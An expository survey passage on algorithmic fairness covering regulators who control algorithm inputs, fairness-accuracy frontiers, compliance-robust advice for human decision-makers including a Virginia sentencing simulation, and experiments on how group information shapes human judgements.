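Morgan and Pass assume a user who knows each group's base rate and the algorithm's error rates and combines them correctly. Few judges are likely to do this in their heads, and field studies would have to show how officials use scores. The user in the theorem sees only the prediction and the group. A real judge also sees the charge and the criminal record, which may explain some of the difference in base rates and so make knowing the group less useful.

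A user who fails to reason this way is not necessarily fairer. In Broward County, 47.5 percent of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. ProPublica warned that officials might overlook this difference. A judge who knew these figures and detained only defendants whose risk of reoffending was above 55 percent would detain the high-risk men but not the high-risk women. Without the figures, she might detain both, even though the women's risk was below her threshold.

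## Choosing the inputs when someone else chooses the decision rule

The hiring manager and the judge both wanted accurate decisions. A regulator may also care about which groups bear the errors, even if the institution that makes the decisions does not. *Algorithm Design*, by Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura (latest version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, May 2026), studies a regulator who can't choose the decision rule but can control the information that goes into it. Whether this regulator should allow group information depends on whether the other inputs always serve the same group better.

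Suppose a health regulator decides which patient information a hospital may use. The hospital then chooses a rule for deciding whom to treat, and it picks the one with the fewest errors overall. It has no preference between groups and knows exactly how the information relates to patients' needs. The error for group g is the average loss among its members,

e(g) = E[ℓ(D, Y) | G = g],

where D is the decision, Y is the patient's true need and ℓ(D, Y) is the loss from making that decision for someone with that need. If every mistake counts as 1, the error is the share of the group that the hospital treats needlessly or wrongly leaves untreated.

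Fairness in this model means a small error gap, |e(A) − e(B)|, not a small disparity. In the hiring example with plentiful data, leaving out sex cuts the disparity from 4 to 0 but raises the expected squared error from 100 to 104 for both groups. The error gap is zero either way, so a regulator who judges fairness by that gap would include sex to make predictions more accurate for both groups.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

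One pair of group errors dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the two groups' errors is no larger, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. Regulators with different aims choose different points on it. One regulator may want the fewest total errors, another the lowest error for the worse-served group, and another the smallest gap.

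A regulator who cares enough about the gap may accept higher errors for both groups to narrow it. Some people have preferences like this. In an experiment by Fisman and colleagues, cited in *Algorithm Design*, 31 percent of participants chose a more equal division of payoffs over one that would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off.

The regulator faces this choice only with certain inputs. Suppose the hospital must use one rule for everyone, and consider the rule that is best for each group:

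- Inputs are group-balanced if each group's best rule gives that group a lower error than the other group.
- Inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both rules.

With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from one group's best rule to the other's, and any move along it helps one group and hurts the other. With skewed inputs, it continues past the worse-served group's best rule to the point with the smallest gap between the groups' errors, and both groups' errors rise along that extra stretch. A regulator can therefore justify making decisions worse for both groups only if the inputs are skewed.

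### Two medical tests

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and half of each group needs treatment. The hospital has one test, which is right for 80 percent of people in group A and wrong for 80 percent of people in group B. This could happen if the test measures a substance in the blood that rises with the disease in one group and falls with it in the other.

If the hospital doesn't know patients' groups, it can follow the test, which gives error rates of 20 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B. It can also do the opposite, which swaps these rates, or treat everyone, which gives 50 percent in both groups. Half of its decisions are wrong whichever rule it picks. This test is a balanced input because following it is best for A and reversing it is best for B. Once the hospital learns patients' groups, it can follow the test for A and reverse it for B, so the error rate is 20 percent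 in both groups, which every regulator prefers.

Now suppose the test is always right for group A and right for 70 percent of group B. Both groups do best if the hospital follows the test, and group A has the lower error, so the input is skewed. A regulator who cares only about total error gains nothing from group information, because the hospital already uses the best rule for both groups.

A regulator who cares about the gap in error rates between the groups does gain from group information. Without it, the regulator can only weaken the test for everyone. Replacing a share t of the results with coin tosses raises the error rate to 0.5t in group A and 0.3 + 0.2t in group B. The gap is then 0.3(1 − t), which reaches zero only at t = 1, when every result is a coin toss and the test is useless. With group information, the regulator can reverse a random 30 percent of group A's results and leave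 group B's alone. The hospital will still follow the results, because they are right 70 percent of the time in both groups.

| What the hospital receives | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test results | 0% | 30% | 15% | 30 points |
| No test results | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Results with 30% of A's reversed | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Equalising the errors makes group A's decisions less accurate without improving group B's. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the regulator dislikes the gap. Suppose the regulator minimises the sum of the two errors plus λ times the gap. This total is 30 + 30λ in the first row, 100 in the second and 60 in the third. A regulator without group information withholds the test if λ is above 7/3, while one with group information blurs group A's results if λ is above 1. A regulator with λ = 3 can therefore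 use group information to equalise errors at 30 percent instead of 50 percent.

### When leaving out the group hurts every regulator

Liang and colleagues prove that excluding group identity is worse for every regulator of this kind if and only if the other inputs are group-balanced. Worse here means that every point on the frontier without group identity is dominated by a point on the frontier with it. The theorem does not cover the case in which one rule is best for both groups and gives them equal errors. The "only if" part, but not the "if" part, assumes that the hospital would prefer either group's best rule to deciding with no information.

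To see why, take any rule on the frontier without group identity and suppose that group B has the higher error. This can't be B's best rule, because with balanced inputs B's best rule gives B the lower error. Group identity lets the hospital use a better rule for B without changing how it treats A, which reduces B's error and narrows the gap. If the errors are equal, neither group has its best rule, so the hospital can use group identity to reduce both errors.

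This argument fails if the inputs are skewed towards A. Under B's best rule, B's error is as low as it can be and A's is no higher. Reducing A's error further would widen the gap, while raising it would make decisions for A worse. A regulator who most prefers this pair of errors therefore gains nothing from group identity, as in the second medical example.

Inputs are likely to be balanced if the same file predicts different outcomes in different groups, and skewed if it predicts the same outcome but does so more accurately for one group. In the hiring example, the best single prediction for women is 62, which gives squared errors of 100 for women and 116 for men. The best for men is 58, which gives 116 for women and 100 for men, so the file is balanced. But if men's scores had a standard deviation of 11 instead of 10, the best prediction for men would give errors of 116 for women and 121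 for men. Women would then have the lower error under both predictions, so the file would be skewed.

For a single linear model, Fallah and colleagues find that the frontier is balanced under mild conditions on how much the two groups' unpredictable variation differs. These conditions can still matter when the groups' averages are close. In the hiring example, the file is balanced only if the two variances differ by less than 16, the square of the true gap.

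*Algorithm Design* tests for balance in two sets of health records. One covers 48,784 patients at a large academic hospital, which used an algorithm to choose people for an intensive care programme. The task was to predict who would have more than six chronic illnesses in the following year. The best rule for Black patients was wrong for 4.2 percent of Black patients and 1.9 percent of white patients. The best rule for white patients was wrong for 4.9 percent of Black patients and 1.8 percent of white patients. The inputs are skewed towards white patients because both rules were wrong less often for them.

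Part of this gap exists because more Black patients were very ill. Predicting that nobody would have more than six illnesses would be wrong for about 6 percent of Black patients and 2 percent of white patients. The skew is evidence of a conflict between accuracy and equal errors, but it doesn't show that the hospital's records describe Black patients poorly.

The other records covered 101,766 hospital stays by people with diabetes, and the task was to predict readmission. The best rule for women and the best rule for men were both wrong for about 39 percent of each group. One rule was about equally accurate for women and men, so accuracy barely conflicted with keeping the error gap small.

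A separate theorem shows that once the regulator can use group identity, excluding any other decision-relevant input is worse for every regulator. An input is decision-relevant if, in each group, it changes the best decision for some people who are otherwise alike. Such an input makes lower errors possible in both groups, and if it helps one group too much, the regulator can blur it for that group. In the second medical example, a regulator who cares mainly about the gap between groups would withhold the test if group information were unavailable, but would use it if the results could be blurred by group.

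### Blurring instead of banning

If the regulator chose the decision rule, extra information could never hurt, because the regulator could ignore it. *Algorithm Design* attributes this result to several papers, including one by Rambachan, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan in which the regulator restricts the algorithm directly. But a hospital that cares only about accuracy will use a test that improves accuracy even if it widens the error gap. A regulator who controls only the inputs may therefore prefer that the hospital have less information.

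The regulator can garble information, which means deliberately making it coarser or adding noise. In 1997, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley gave the law school's admissions committee score ranges instead of applicants' exact scores on the law school entrance exam. The US Census Bureau adds random noise to its data to protect privacy. A ban is an extreme form of garbling because it removes an input completely.

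Liang and colleagues show that a regulator who can garble the inputs freely can achieve any pair of errors that is possible with those inputs, provided that the hospital does at least as well as it would with no information. The regulator can do this by reducing everything known about a patient to a message of "treat" or "don't treat". The hospital will follow these messages if they lead to fewer errors than treating everyone or no one.

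But this condition can be restrictive. About 11 percent of the patients at the academic hospital were Black, so predicting that nobody will be very ill is wrong for only about 2.5 percent of patients overall. The error rate for Black patients can't fall below about 4.2 percent, so equal error rates would mean a rate of at least 4.2 percent for everyone. A hospital that wants the fewest errors would do better to ignore the regulator's messages and enrol nobody, so a regulator who insists on equal error rates here needs to control the decisions directly.

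Garbling by group can also conflict with equal treatment. In the second medical example, the hospital needn't know anyone's group, and it applies the same rule to every patient's result. Yet everyone in group B whose original result was positive gets treatment, compared with 70 percent of such patients in group A. Liang and colleagues note that it is unclear how to apply the idea of equal treatment when one body shapes the information and another decides.

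### Test scores in university admissions

These results suggest that a university's reasons for dropping entrance exams depend on whether it may use applicants' race. A 2020 report by the University of California's academic senate found that exam scores helped predict success at college even when high school grades were known, in every demographic group it considered. Other research cited in *Algorithm Design* found that scores on the SAT, a standard entrance exam, predicted college grades better for students from high-income families than for those from low-income families.

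If admissions officers could use group identity, every regulator in the model would do better by letting them have some information from scores than by banning scores completely. A regulator who cares mainly about accuracy would give the officers all the scores. One who cares strongly about the error gap would give them full scores for the disadvantaged group and blurred scores for the advantaged group. Before the University of California stopped considering scores in 2021, Berkeley sometimes used them in a partly similar way, to find applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds who would otherwise have been ineligible.

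The Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in US college admissions in 2023. If test scores predict better for one group and the ruling prevents admissions officers from adjusting for that, a regulator who cares enough about the gap in accuracy may prefer to exclude the scores too.

This argument doesn't settle whether universities should drop scores, because the main model leaves out the limited number of places and applicants' unequal access to the tests. The theorem also compares a ban with the best possible blurring, but few universities would want to add random noise to some applicants' scores based on their group. If the only options are to reveal every score or none, a ban can be better even when officers know each applicant's group. In the second medical example, a regulator with λ = 3 would withhold the test if blurring were impossible.

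### If the decision-maker is biased or knows more

The hospital in the model has correct beliefs and sees only what the regulator passes on. A person with mistaken beliefs, like the hiring manager, might misjudge even carefully blurred information. The regulator also has to know how the hospital weighs errors in each group in order to predict its response.

An appendix to *Algorithm Design* finds that even when a decision-maker wants one group to have more errors, providing information about the group can be the regulator's best choice if the bias is not too strong. For example, suppose the hospital using the first medical test wants few errors in group A but counts each error in group B as half a point in its favour. It will follow the test for everyone, with error rates of 20 percent in A and 80 percent in B. Telling it each patient's group would not change its decisions, because following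 the test already does group B as much harm as possible.

The regulator can instead reverse group B's results before passing them on and keep the groups hidden. The results are then right for 80 percent of patients in each group. The hospital can no longer harm B without harming A equally, and it cares more about A, so it follows the results and the error rate is 20 percent in both groups. But doctors usually meet their patients, and if they can see who belongs to group B, they can go against the corrected results for those patients and bring B's error rate back up to 80 percent.

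### Testing whether an algorithm can improve on both goals

An institution may claim that its algorithm's unequal results are necessary for accuracy. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) test such claims in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* by looking for an alternative that is both fairer and more accurate. They split the data at random, train the alternative on one part and compare it with the existing algorithm on the rest. They repeat this several times and use the median p-value, which makes it harder for an analyst to get a desired result by choosing a favorable split.

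They applied this test to the academic hospital's programme, which enrolled the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores. Race was not an input to the existing algorithm or the alternatives. They judged accuracy for each group by how many chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had in the following year, because the programme was meant for the sickest people. Averaged over seven splits, the results were:

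| Average chronic illnesses among enrolled patients | Black patients | White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's algorithm | 6.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Alternative | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.25 |

The alternative selected sicker patients from both groups and nearly closed the gap. The median p-value was 0.0001. In further tests, Auerbach and colleagues found that the hospital could cut the gap by 64 percent without losing accuracy for either group. The hospital may still have to choose between accuracy and a small gap at the frontier because of the inputs, but its algorithm was well short of the frontier.

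The result depends on what the hospital is trying to achieve. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by patients' healthcare costs instead of their illnesses, the test did not establish that the hospital could improve both accuracy and fairness. A regulator who accepts cost as the hospital's aim might accept a gap that is unnecessary if the aim is to find the sickest patients. Failing to find a better algorithm also doesn't prove that none exists, because the analyst may have searched badly.

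*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) estimates the frontier itself instead of relying on one candidate. For every way of weighting the two groups' errors, it estimates the lowest weighted total that any rule can achieve. Together these totals determine the whole set of achievable errors. A regulator can then test whether each group's best rule favours that group, and therefore whether excluding group identity would be worse for every regulator in the model.

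Both methods need to know the outcome for everyone in the test data, but a bank has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the approach to such cases. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates. If the data show that a yes-or-no algorithm is not on the frontier, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

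To estimate the frontier exactly, Liu and colleagues have to assume that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would have had the same outcomes on average. That assumption is doubtful if loan officers chose between them using something they saw in person and didn't record.

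## Advice that people follow for some groups and not for others

The hospital in *Algorithm Design* uses the information it receives in the way that best serves its aims. Other decision-makers are less predictable. If they follow advice for one group but not the other, their decisions can be less fair than they were without it, even when the advice is equally favourable to both groups.

Judges in Virginia seem to have rejected software's recommendations for alternatives to jail, such as probation, more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study led by Yi-Jen Ho of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in which software scored the offender's risk of reoffending. Black offenders received jail terms about a month longer on average than similar white offenders. The same recommendations, however,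 narrowed the gap between men and women.

### Equal advice, unequal results

Suppose a loan officer, without advice, approves 40 percent of deserving applicants (those who would repay) from a disadvantaged group and 60 percent of those from a favoured group, a gap of 20 points. A program then advises her to approve 70 percent of deserving applicants in each group. If she follows this advice for everyone, the gap closes. If she follows it only for the favoured group, that group's rate rises to 70 percent while the other's stays at 40, and the gap grows to 30 points.

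Advice of 50 percent for both groups can't widen the gap, whomever she follows it for:

| She follows the advice for | Gap if the advice is 70% | Gap if the advice is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 points | 20 points |
| The favoured group only | 30 points | 10 points |
| The disadvantaged group only | 10 points, reversed | 10 points |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

### Guarding against every pattern

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, work out which advice is safe in this way. Let g be 1 for the favoured group and 0 for the disadvantaged one. The officer's unaided approval rate for people with features x in group g is u(x, g), and the advised rate is f(x, g). Compliance c(x, g) is 1 if she follows the advice for these people and 0 if she keeps to her own judgement. Her final approval rate is then

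d(x, g) = c(x, g) f(x, g) + (1 − c(x, g)) u(x, g).

Ge and colleagues measure fairness by equality of opportunity, which requires error rates to be equal across groups only for deserving people. The average rates among deserving members of group g are ū(g), f̄(g) and d̄(g). The gap in the decision-maker's final decisions is |d̄(1) − d̄(0)|, and advice is fair in isolation if f̄(1) = f̄(0).

Advice is compliance-robustly fair if no compliance pattern makes the gap larger than the unaided gap, ū(1) − ū(0). A designer can't promise to shrink the gap, because the officer is free to ignore all the advice. Ge and colleagues prove that advice is robust in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

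- |f̄(1) − f̄(0)| ≤ ū(1) − ū(0), so the gap in the advice is no larger than her own.
- f(x, 0) ≥ u(x, 0) for every x, so the advice is never stricter than she is with the disadvantaged group.
- f(x, 1) ≤ u(x, 1) for every x, so the advice is never more generous than she is to the favoured group.

If these conditions hold, following the advice can only raise the disadvantaged group's approval rate and lower the favoured group's. The original gap therefore can't grow, although it could reverse. A reversed gap is largest when she follows all the advice. It then equals the gap in the advice, which is no larger than the original gap.

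Advice that breaks any of the conditions can do harm. If the advice has a larger gap between groups than the decision-maker's own decisions, she makes her decisions less fair when she follows all of it. If the advice is stricter than she is with even one type of applicant from the disadvantaged group, she widens the gap when she follows it only for that type.

Advice that looks safe on average can still widen the gap between groups. Suppose half of the deserving applicants in each group are salaried and half are self-employed. Unaided, the officer approves 50 percent of salaried and 30 percent of self-employed applicants in the disadvantaged group, and 70 and 50 percent in the favoured group. The program advises approving 80 percent of salaried and 20 percent of self-employed applicants in both groups, which averages 50 percent, like the harmless advice in the table. But if she follows it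 only for the favoured group's salaried applicants and the disadvantaged group's self-employed ones, the groups' approval rates become 65 and 35 percent, and the gap grows from 20 to 30 points.

If the designer knew that employment didn't affect whether the decision-maker follows the advice, the averages would be enough and this advice would be safe. More generally, a designer who knows what compliance depends on has more advice to choose from.

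The theorem also covers people who follow advice at random, who follow it only when it is close to their own view, or who take a weighted average of the advice and their own judgement. Ge and colleagues note that this averaging is common in studies of how people use algorithms.

When a decision-maker is already fair, the only advice sure to keep her decisions fair, even if she follows it for only some groups, is advice that repeats those decisions, however inaccurate they are. If the officer approves 50 percent of deserving applicants in each group, advice to approve 60 percent in each could create a 10-point gap, because she might follow it for only one group.

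### The most accurate robust advice

Ge and colleagues find the best robust advice by minimising the expected loss E[ℓ(f(X, G), Y)] subject to the three conditions. Let f\*(x, g) be the most accurate advice without these conditions. If the loss is squared error, f\*(x, g) is the share of people with features x in group g who repay.

The program usually advises the higher of u and f\* for the disadvantaged group and the lower of the two for the favoured group. If these rates would reverse the gap and make it larger than the original, the program moves some of them back towards the officer's own decisions.

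Suppose all the files are alike, and 55 percent of the disadvantaged group and 70 percent of the favoured group repay. The officer's own rates are again 40 and 60 percent, so she is too strict with both groups. The best robust advice is 55 percent for the disadvantaged group and 60 percent for the favoured group. This corrects her strictness only with the disadvantaged group, because advising 70 percent for the favoured group could widen the gap.

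Robust advice can make a decision-maker more accurate whenever her decisions have a gap between the groups and she either underrates some type of applicant in the disadvantaged group or overrates some type in the favoured group. If her only mistakes are overrating disadvantaged applicants or underrating favoured ones, correcting any of them could widen the gap, so no robust advice can make her more accurate.

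Following only part of the best robust advice can't reduce her accuracy either, if the designer knows her unaided rates and f\*. Each piece of advice either repeats her own rate or moves it towards the most accurate one. Giving her the best possible predictions for every compliance pattern would be much harder. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) shows that if physicians choose when to comply in arbitrary ways, a single predictor would have to be optimal for every possible subgroup of patients at once. No realistic amount of data is enough for that, but the problem becomes manageable if simple rules about patients' recorded features describe when physicians comply.

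### When advice cannot have all three properties

The advice of 55 and 60 percent is robust and improves accuracy, but it isn't fair in isolation. Ge and colleagues prove that in some cases no advice can be robust, fair in isolation and at least as accurate as the human. In one version of their example, all files are alike, the groups are the same size, and 10 percent of the disadvantaged group and 90 percent of the favoured group repay.

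| | Rate, disadvantaged group | Rate, favoured group | Gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 5% | 90% | 85 points | 0.091 |
| Most accurate robust advice | 10% | 90% | 80 points | 0.090 |
| Most accurate equal advice | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |

Equal advice removes the gap but makes the error almost three times as large. The same conflict arises with less extreme numbers. If 42 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other repay, and the officer approves 40 and 60 percent respectively, her squared error is 0.242. The best equal advice, 51 percent for both groups, has an error of 0.250.

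The conflict disappears if the most accurate advice is already fair in isolation and the officer makes at least one mistake that robust advice can correct. Ge and colleagues think it unlikely that the most accurate advice will be exactly fair, but the conflict can disappear even when it isn't. Suppose again that the files are alike and the groups are the same size. Suppose also that the officer is right about the overall repayment rate but puts the gap between the groups at δ when it is really Δ. As in the hiring example, her mistake adds (δ − Δ)²/4 to the squared error, while equal advice at the overall rate adds Δ²/4, so equal advice is more accurate than she is whenever the true gap is less than half of hers. If she approves 40 and 60 percent of the two groups when 48 and 52 percent repay, advice of 50 percent for everyone has all three properties.

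The conflict is therefore most likely when the groups really differ and the decision-maker already judges them reasonably well. Ge and colleagues suggest that the designer should then stop requiring the advice to be fair in isolation, since the aim is to improve the final decisions. They also show that selective compliance can undo the benefits of fair advice under other measures of fairness, including equal selection rates and equal error rates.

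### A simulation with Virginia's judges

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk assessment to help judges divert low-risk people from prison. Ge and colleagues used 22,433 sentencing events involving 206 judges from 2000 to 2004 to simulate how different tools would have affected sentencing. The defendants were Black or white, had no record of violence, and faced jail or prison for drug, larceny or fraud offences.

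Ge and colleagues used 15,106 sentences from before the tool was introduced to study how judges decided unaided. They assumed that a judge saw a defendant as low-risk if the sentence was far below the state's guidelines, for example six months or less when the guidelines recommended more than a year. They trained a model to predict this leniency from the defendant's recorded features and the judge's identity. They then used 7,327 sentences from 2003 and 2004 to estimate when each judge followed the tool's advice.

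They combined these estimates to simulate the decisions of 170 judges with four tools. The conventionally fair tool gives deserving Black and white defendants equally favourable scores on average, where "deserving" means having no new felony conviction within three years of release.

| Tool | Accuracy compared with the judge alone | Fairness compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's tool, reconstructed | Worse for nearly every judge | Worse for nearly every judge |
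| Most accurate tool | Significantly better | Worse for 54% of judges |
| Conventionally fair tool | Better on average, worse for 27% of judges | Better on average, worse for 14% of judges |
| Compliance-robust tool | Better for almost every judge | Better for almost every judge, slightly worse for 2 |

Making the tool fair in isolation cut the share of judges who became less fair from 54 to 14 percent. The robust tool removed nearly all the remaining harm, and Ge and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to estimation error.

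To see how the harm arose, Ge and colleagues looked at 21 judges whose decisions became less fair with all three of the other tools. When one of those tools was more lenient than the judge, these judges were more likely to follow it for white defendants than for Black ones. The robust tool largely prevents this because it never recommends more leniency towards the favoured group than the judge already shows. Since the researchers chose these judges for having become less fair, the pattern helps to explain the harm but doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

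The simulation's poor result for Virginia's own tool is harder to accept. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared actual sentences and found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, although disparities grew in the courts it seemed to influence most. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the simulation uses a different measure of fairness and relies on modelled decisions. But the difference between the results is a reason not to treat the simulated figures as estimates of what happened in court.

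### What the guarantee requires

The designer has to know how the person decides without advice. If each estimated approval rate is within ε of the true one, Ge and colleagues can guarantee only that the gap will grow by at most 4ε, which is 12 points when the estimates are off by up to 3 points. Suppose the loan officer approves 43 and 57 percent, a gap of 14 points, but the designer estimates 40 and 60. Advice that repeats these estimates would look harmless to the designer, but following it would widen the officer's gap to 20 points.

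In Virginia, the estimates rested on an average of fewer than 100 earlier sentences per judge, spread over many combinations of age, sex, race and offence, so the model inferred much of each judge's behaviour from other judges' decisions. Judges may also have seen things about defendants that the records left out.

The robust tool in the simulation was also different for each judge, so a defendant's score could depend on which courtroom the case went to. It may be impossible to build one tool that is robust for everyone. Suppose one loan officer approves 30 percent of deserving applicants from the disadvantaged group and 40 percent from the favoured group, while a colleague approves 70 and 80 percent. Advice that is robust for both officers would have to recommend approving at least 70 percent of deserving applicants from the disadvantaged group and at most 40 percent from the favoured group.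 That is a gap of at least 30 points, though each officer's own gap is only 10.

Robust advice will also usually differ by group, even for people with the same file, which the law may or may not allow. Group-blind advice can be robust only if, for every type of file, the decision-maker is at least as generous to the favoured group as to the disadvantaged one. If a loan officer is stricter with self-employed applicants from the favoured group than with those from the other group, advice that uses a single rate for all self-employed applicants cannot be robust.

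The guarantee is relative to the decision-maker's past record. If an officer approves 10 percent of deserving applicants in one group and 90 percent in the other, robust advice may still produce an 80-point gap. The guarantee can also require withholding good advice. Among the Virginia judges who became less fair, the harm was greatest for women aged 40 to 50 with earlier convictions who faced prison for drug offences. The robust tool prevented this harm by copying the judges' own decisions for the favoured group. If those judges were too harsh on some white women, the tool would have left those women in prison to avoid widening the racial gap with a more lenient recommendation. A court that cares about every defendant's liberty as well as the gap might reasonably prefer to give the lenient recommendation to both groups and work on getting judges to follow it.

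The simulation also assumes that judges would have followed a new tool's advice for the same defendants as they did the old tool's. This may not hold. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, propose that judges respond more to advice when they see it more often, and less when a tool flags many people as high-risk or makes visible mistakes. Their models are based on earlier psychological research, but there is field evidence that the form of the advice matters. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky bail judges who already had risk levels when the state added explicit recommendations in 2011. The recommendations alone made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to set lenient bail in marginal cases.

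The robust tool's fairness guarantee holds for any pattern of compliance. But a different pattern could change the size of the gains, and judges who ignored the tool completely would gain nothing. The figures of 54 and 14 percent for the competing tools could also change, so the simulation is better evidence that selective compliance can do harm than of how often it would.

Even the guarantee assumes that each decision is the person's original judgement, the advice, or something in between. But advice may change how people judge the cases where they don't follow it. Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who sees scores for only some defendants may infer patterns from those scores and apply them to the other defendants.

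People can also misunderstand advice and move away from it. The hiring manager's disparity grew when he mistook aware advice for blind advice, even though the advice was safe under the three conditions because it lowered the estimate for the group he favoured and raised the estimate for the other. Predicting such a mistake requires a model of what the person believes about the advice, as in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, and not just a list of when the person might follow it.

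## Experiments that vary what people are told about groups

Researchers can test whether group information in advice makes decisions more or less equal by giving that information to some people and withholding it from others. Few have done this with algorithmic advice. The March 2023 version of *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* reports one such lab experiment, which accompanies the theory of mistaken beliefs. Other experiments have changed what employers know about groups or individuals without involving an algorithm.

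### Guessing scores on a maths test

Gillis and colleagues recruited 1,241 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and asked them to guess how well other people had done on a maths test. The test had six questions, and 396 people (207 men and 189 women) had taken it for an earlier study. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles, which gave a test-taker's sex, age and whether or not they had a four-year degree. The participants made 14,248 guesses. Their pay depended on the squared error of their guesses so, like the hiring manager in the theory, they did best by giving their honest estimate.

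Each profile came with an average score of earlier test-takers, which played the part of the algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions. The planned numbers come from the registration of *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* in November 2022:

| Detail in the average | Blind version | Aware version | Planned participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | People of the same sex | 125 in each |
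| Age | People in the same age range | Same age range and sex | 375 in each |
| Age and education | Same age range and education | Same age range, education and sex | 125 in each |

The age versions had the most participants because the researchers calculated from a pilot that 750 people would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting a 6-percentage-point shift in how women were rated relative to men. Their main test could detect only a shift in women's favour. All participants also learned the overall average score, so the blind average with no detail added almost no information.

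In the full group of test-takers, women scored higher than men on average. Participants given blind advice still rated women below men, but the gap was smaller when the average took account of age and education. With aware advice, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero at all three levels of detail. The aware averages were higher for women than for men, so participants seem to have adjusted their ratings only part of the way towards those averages.

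These results are weighted by how common people like those in each profile were among the test-takers. The weights matter because fewer women than men had degrees, but the researchers picked extra women with degrees so that the 12 female and 12 male profiles had the same mix of ages and education. Without the weights, participants with blind advice rated women and men about equally, while those with aware advice rated women higher. Aware advice therefore made the absolute difference larger but brought it closer to the true difference.

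A made-up example shows how the same guesses can produce both results. Suppose 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men have degrees. Women with degrees average 70 points, men with degrees average 58, and everyone else averages 50. Participants with blind advice guess 60 for anyone with a degree and 50 for anyone without one. Aware advice leads them to add 1 point to their guess for each woman.

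| Women's average minus men's | Weighted to the population | Balanced profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses with blind advice | −1 | 0 |
| Guesses with aware advice | 0 | 1 |
| True scores | 4 | 6 |

With blind advice, these participants give a woman and a man with the same profile the same score. They still rate women lower overall, because fewer women have degrees and the participants don't realise that women with degrees do much better than men with degrees. Gillis and colleagues attribute their result to this kind of misjudgement, not to open bias against women. In their data, women's lead came largely from women with degrees, particularly older ones.

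This explanation makes the experiment a weaker test of the theory. The theorems apply to people with the same file and assume that the decision-maker exaggerates a real gap between them. In the balanced comparison, participants saw roughly no gap, although women were actually ahead. In that case, the model predicts that aware advice will increase the disparity while correcting the belief, and it did. The weighted comparison looks more like the reversal, but it compares average ratings of groups with different files, which the theorems don't cover. Gillis and colleagues say the theory would need to be extended to explain it.

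The experiment supports the idea that people can learn something about groups from separate averages that they can't learn from a pooled average. However, unlike the hiring manager in the model, who sees only one prediction, participants with aware advice saw averages for both women and men as they went through the profiles, so they could compare them. The researchers planned to compare each participant's first four guesses with the last four, which could help show how much people learned along the way.

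The 2023 version of *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* describes the experiment as "preliminary and incomplete". The abstract for a June 2025 talk on the paper says more firmly that the experiment confirms that leaving out protected characteristics "can have unintended consequences for fairness". This is a weaker claim than saying that aware advice reduces disparity, and it is consistent with both ways of weighting the results.

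### Women, men and birth months

Coffman, Exley and Niederle (2018), in *When gender discrimination is not about gender*, found that information about groups can also create a disparity. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to take easy and hard quizzes in maths and sports. Another 800 people acted as employers and chose between these workers. Employers could see the workers' scores on the easy quiz, and earned 10 cents for each question their chosen worker had answered correctly on the hard quiz.

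All the men available for hire were born in odd months and all the women in even months. Some employers saw the workers labelled by sex, and others saw the same workers labelled only by birth month. If employers disliked hiring women, they should have hired women less often when the labels showed sex than when they showed birth month.

Before hiring anyone, employers studied charts of how each group had scored on the easy quiz. The men averaged 3.96 out of 10 in maths and 5.50 in sports, while the women averaged 3.27 and 4.50. Before seeing the charts, employers who saw the sex labels expected a larger gap than those who saw the month labels. Afterwards, their beliefs were similar, so people can learn about groups from figures this detailed.

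When a man and a woman had the same score on the easy quiz, employers hired the woman in 43 percent of decisions. When the labels showed only months, they hired the even-month worker in 37 percent. Both figures are significantly below the 50 percent expected if employers had ignored the group. Employers who believed the gap between the groups was larger were less likely to hire from the lower-scoring group, and women did no worse than even-month workers. Coffman and colleagues therefore attribute the discrimination to beliefs, both in this version and in the published one, *The Role of Beliefs in Driving Gender Discrimination*.

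Employers might have hidden a dislike of women because they didn't want to look sexist. To test this, the researchers gave them an excuse not to hire women. In some decisions, hiring the woman carried a risk, sometimes as small as 1 percent, that the employer would earn nothing. Employers still hired women no less often than even-month workers.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 800 new employers and no charts. These employers discriminated against women as much as the first group had, but did not discriminate against even-month workers. The charts had therefore created discrimination only where employers had no prior reason to expect a difference.

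The first result fits the theory, in which learning about a real gap reduces discrimination only if people had exaggerated it. Even then, the improvement might not show up when employers choose between two workers. An employer who thought men would get two more questions right than women, and now thinks they will get one more, still earns more on average by hiring the man.

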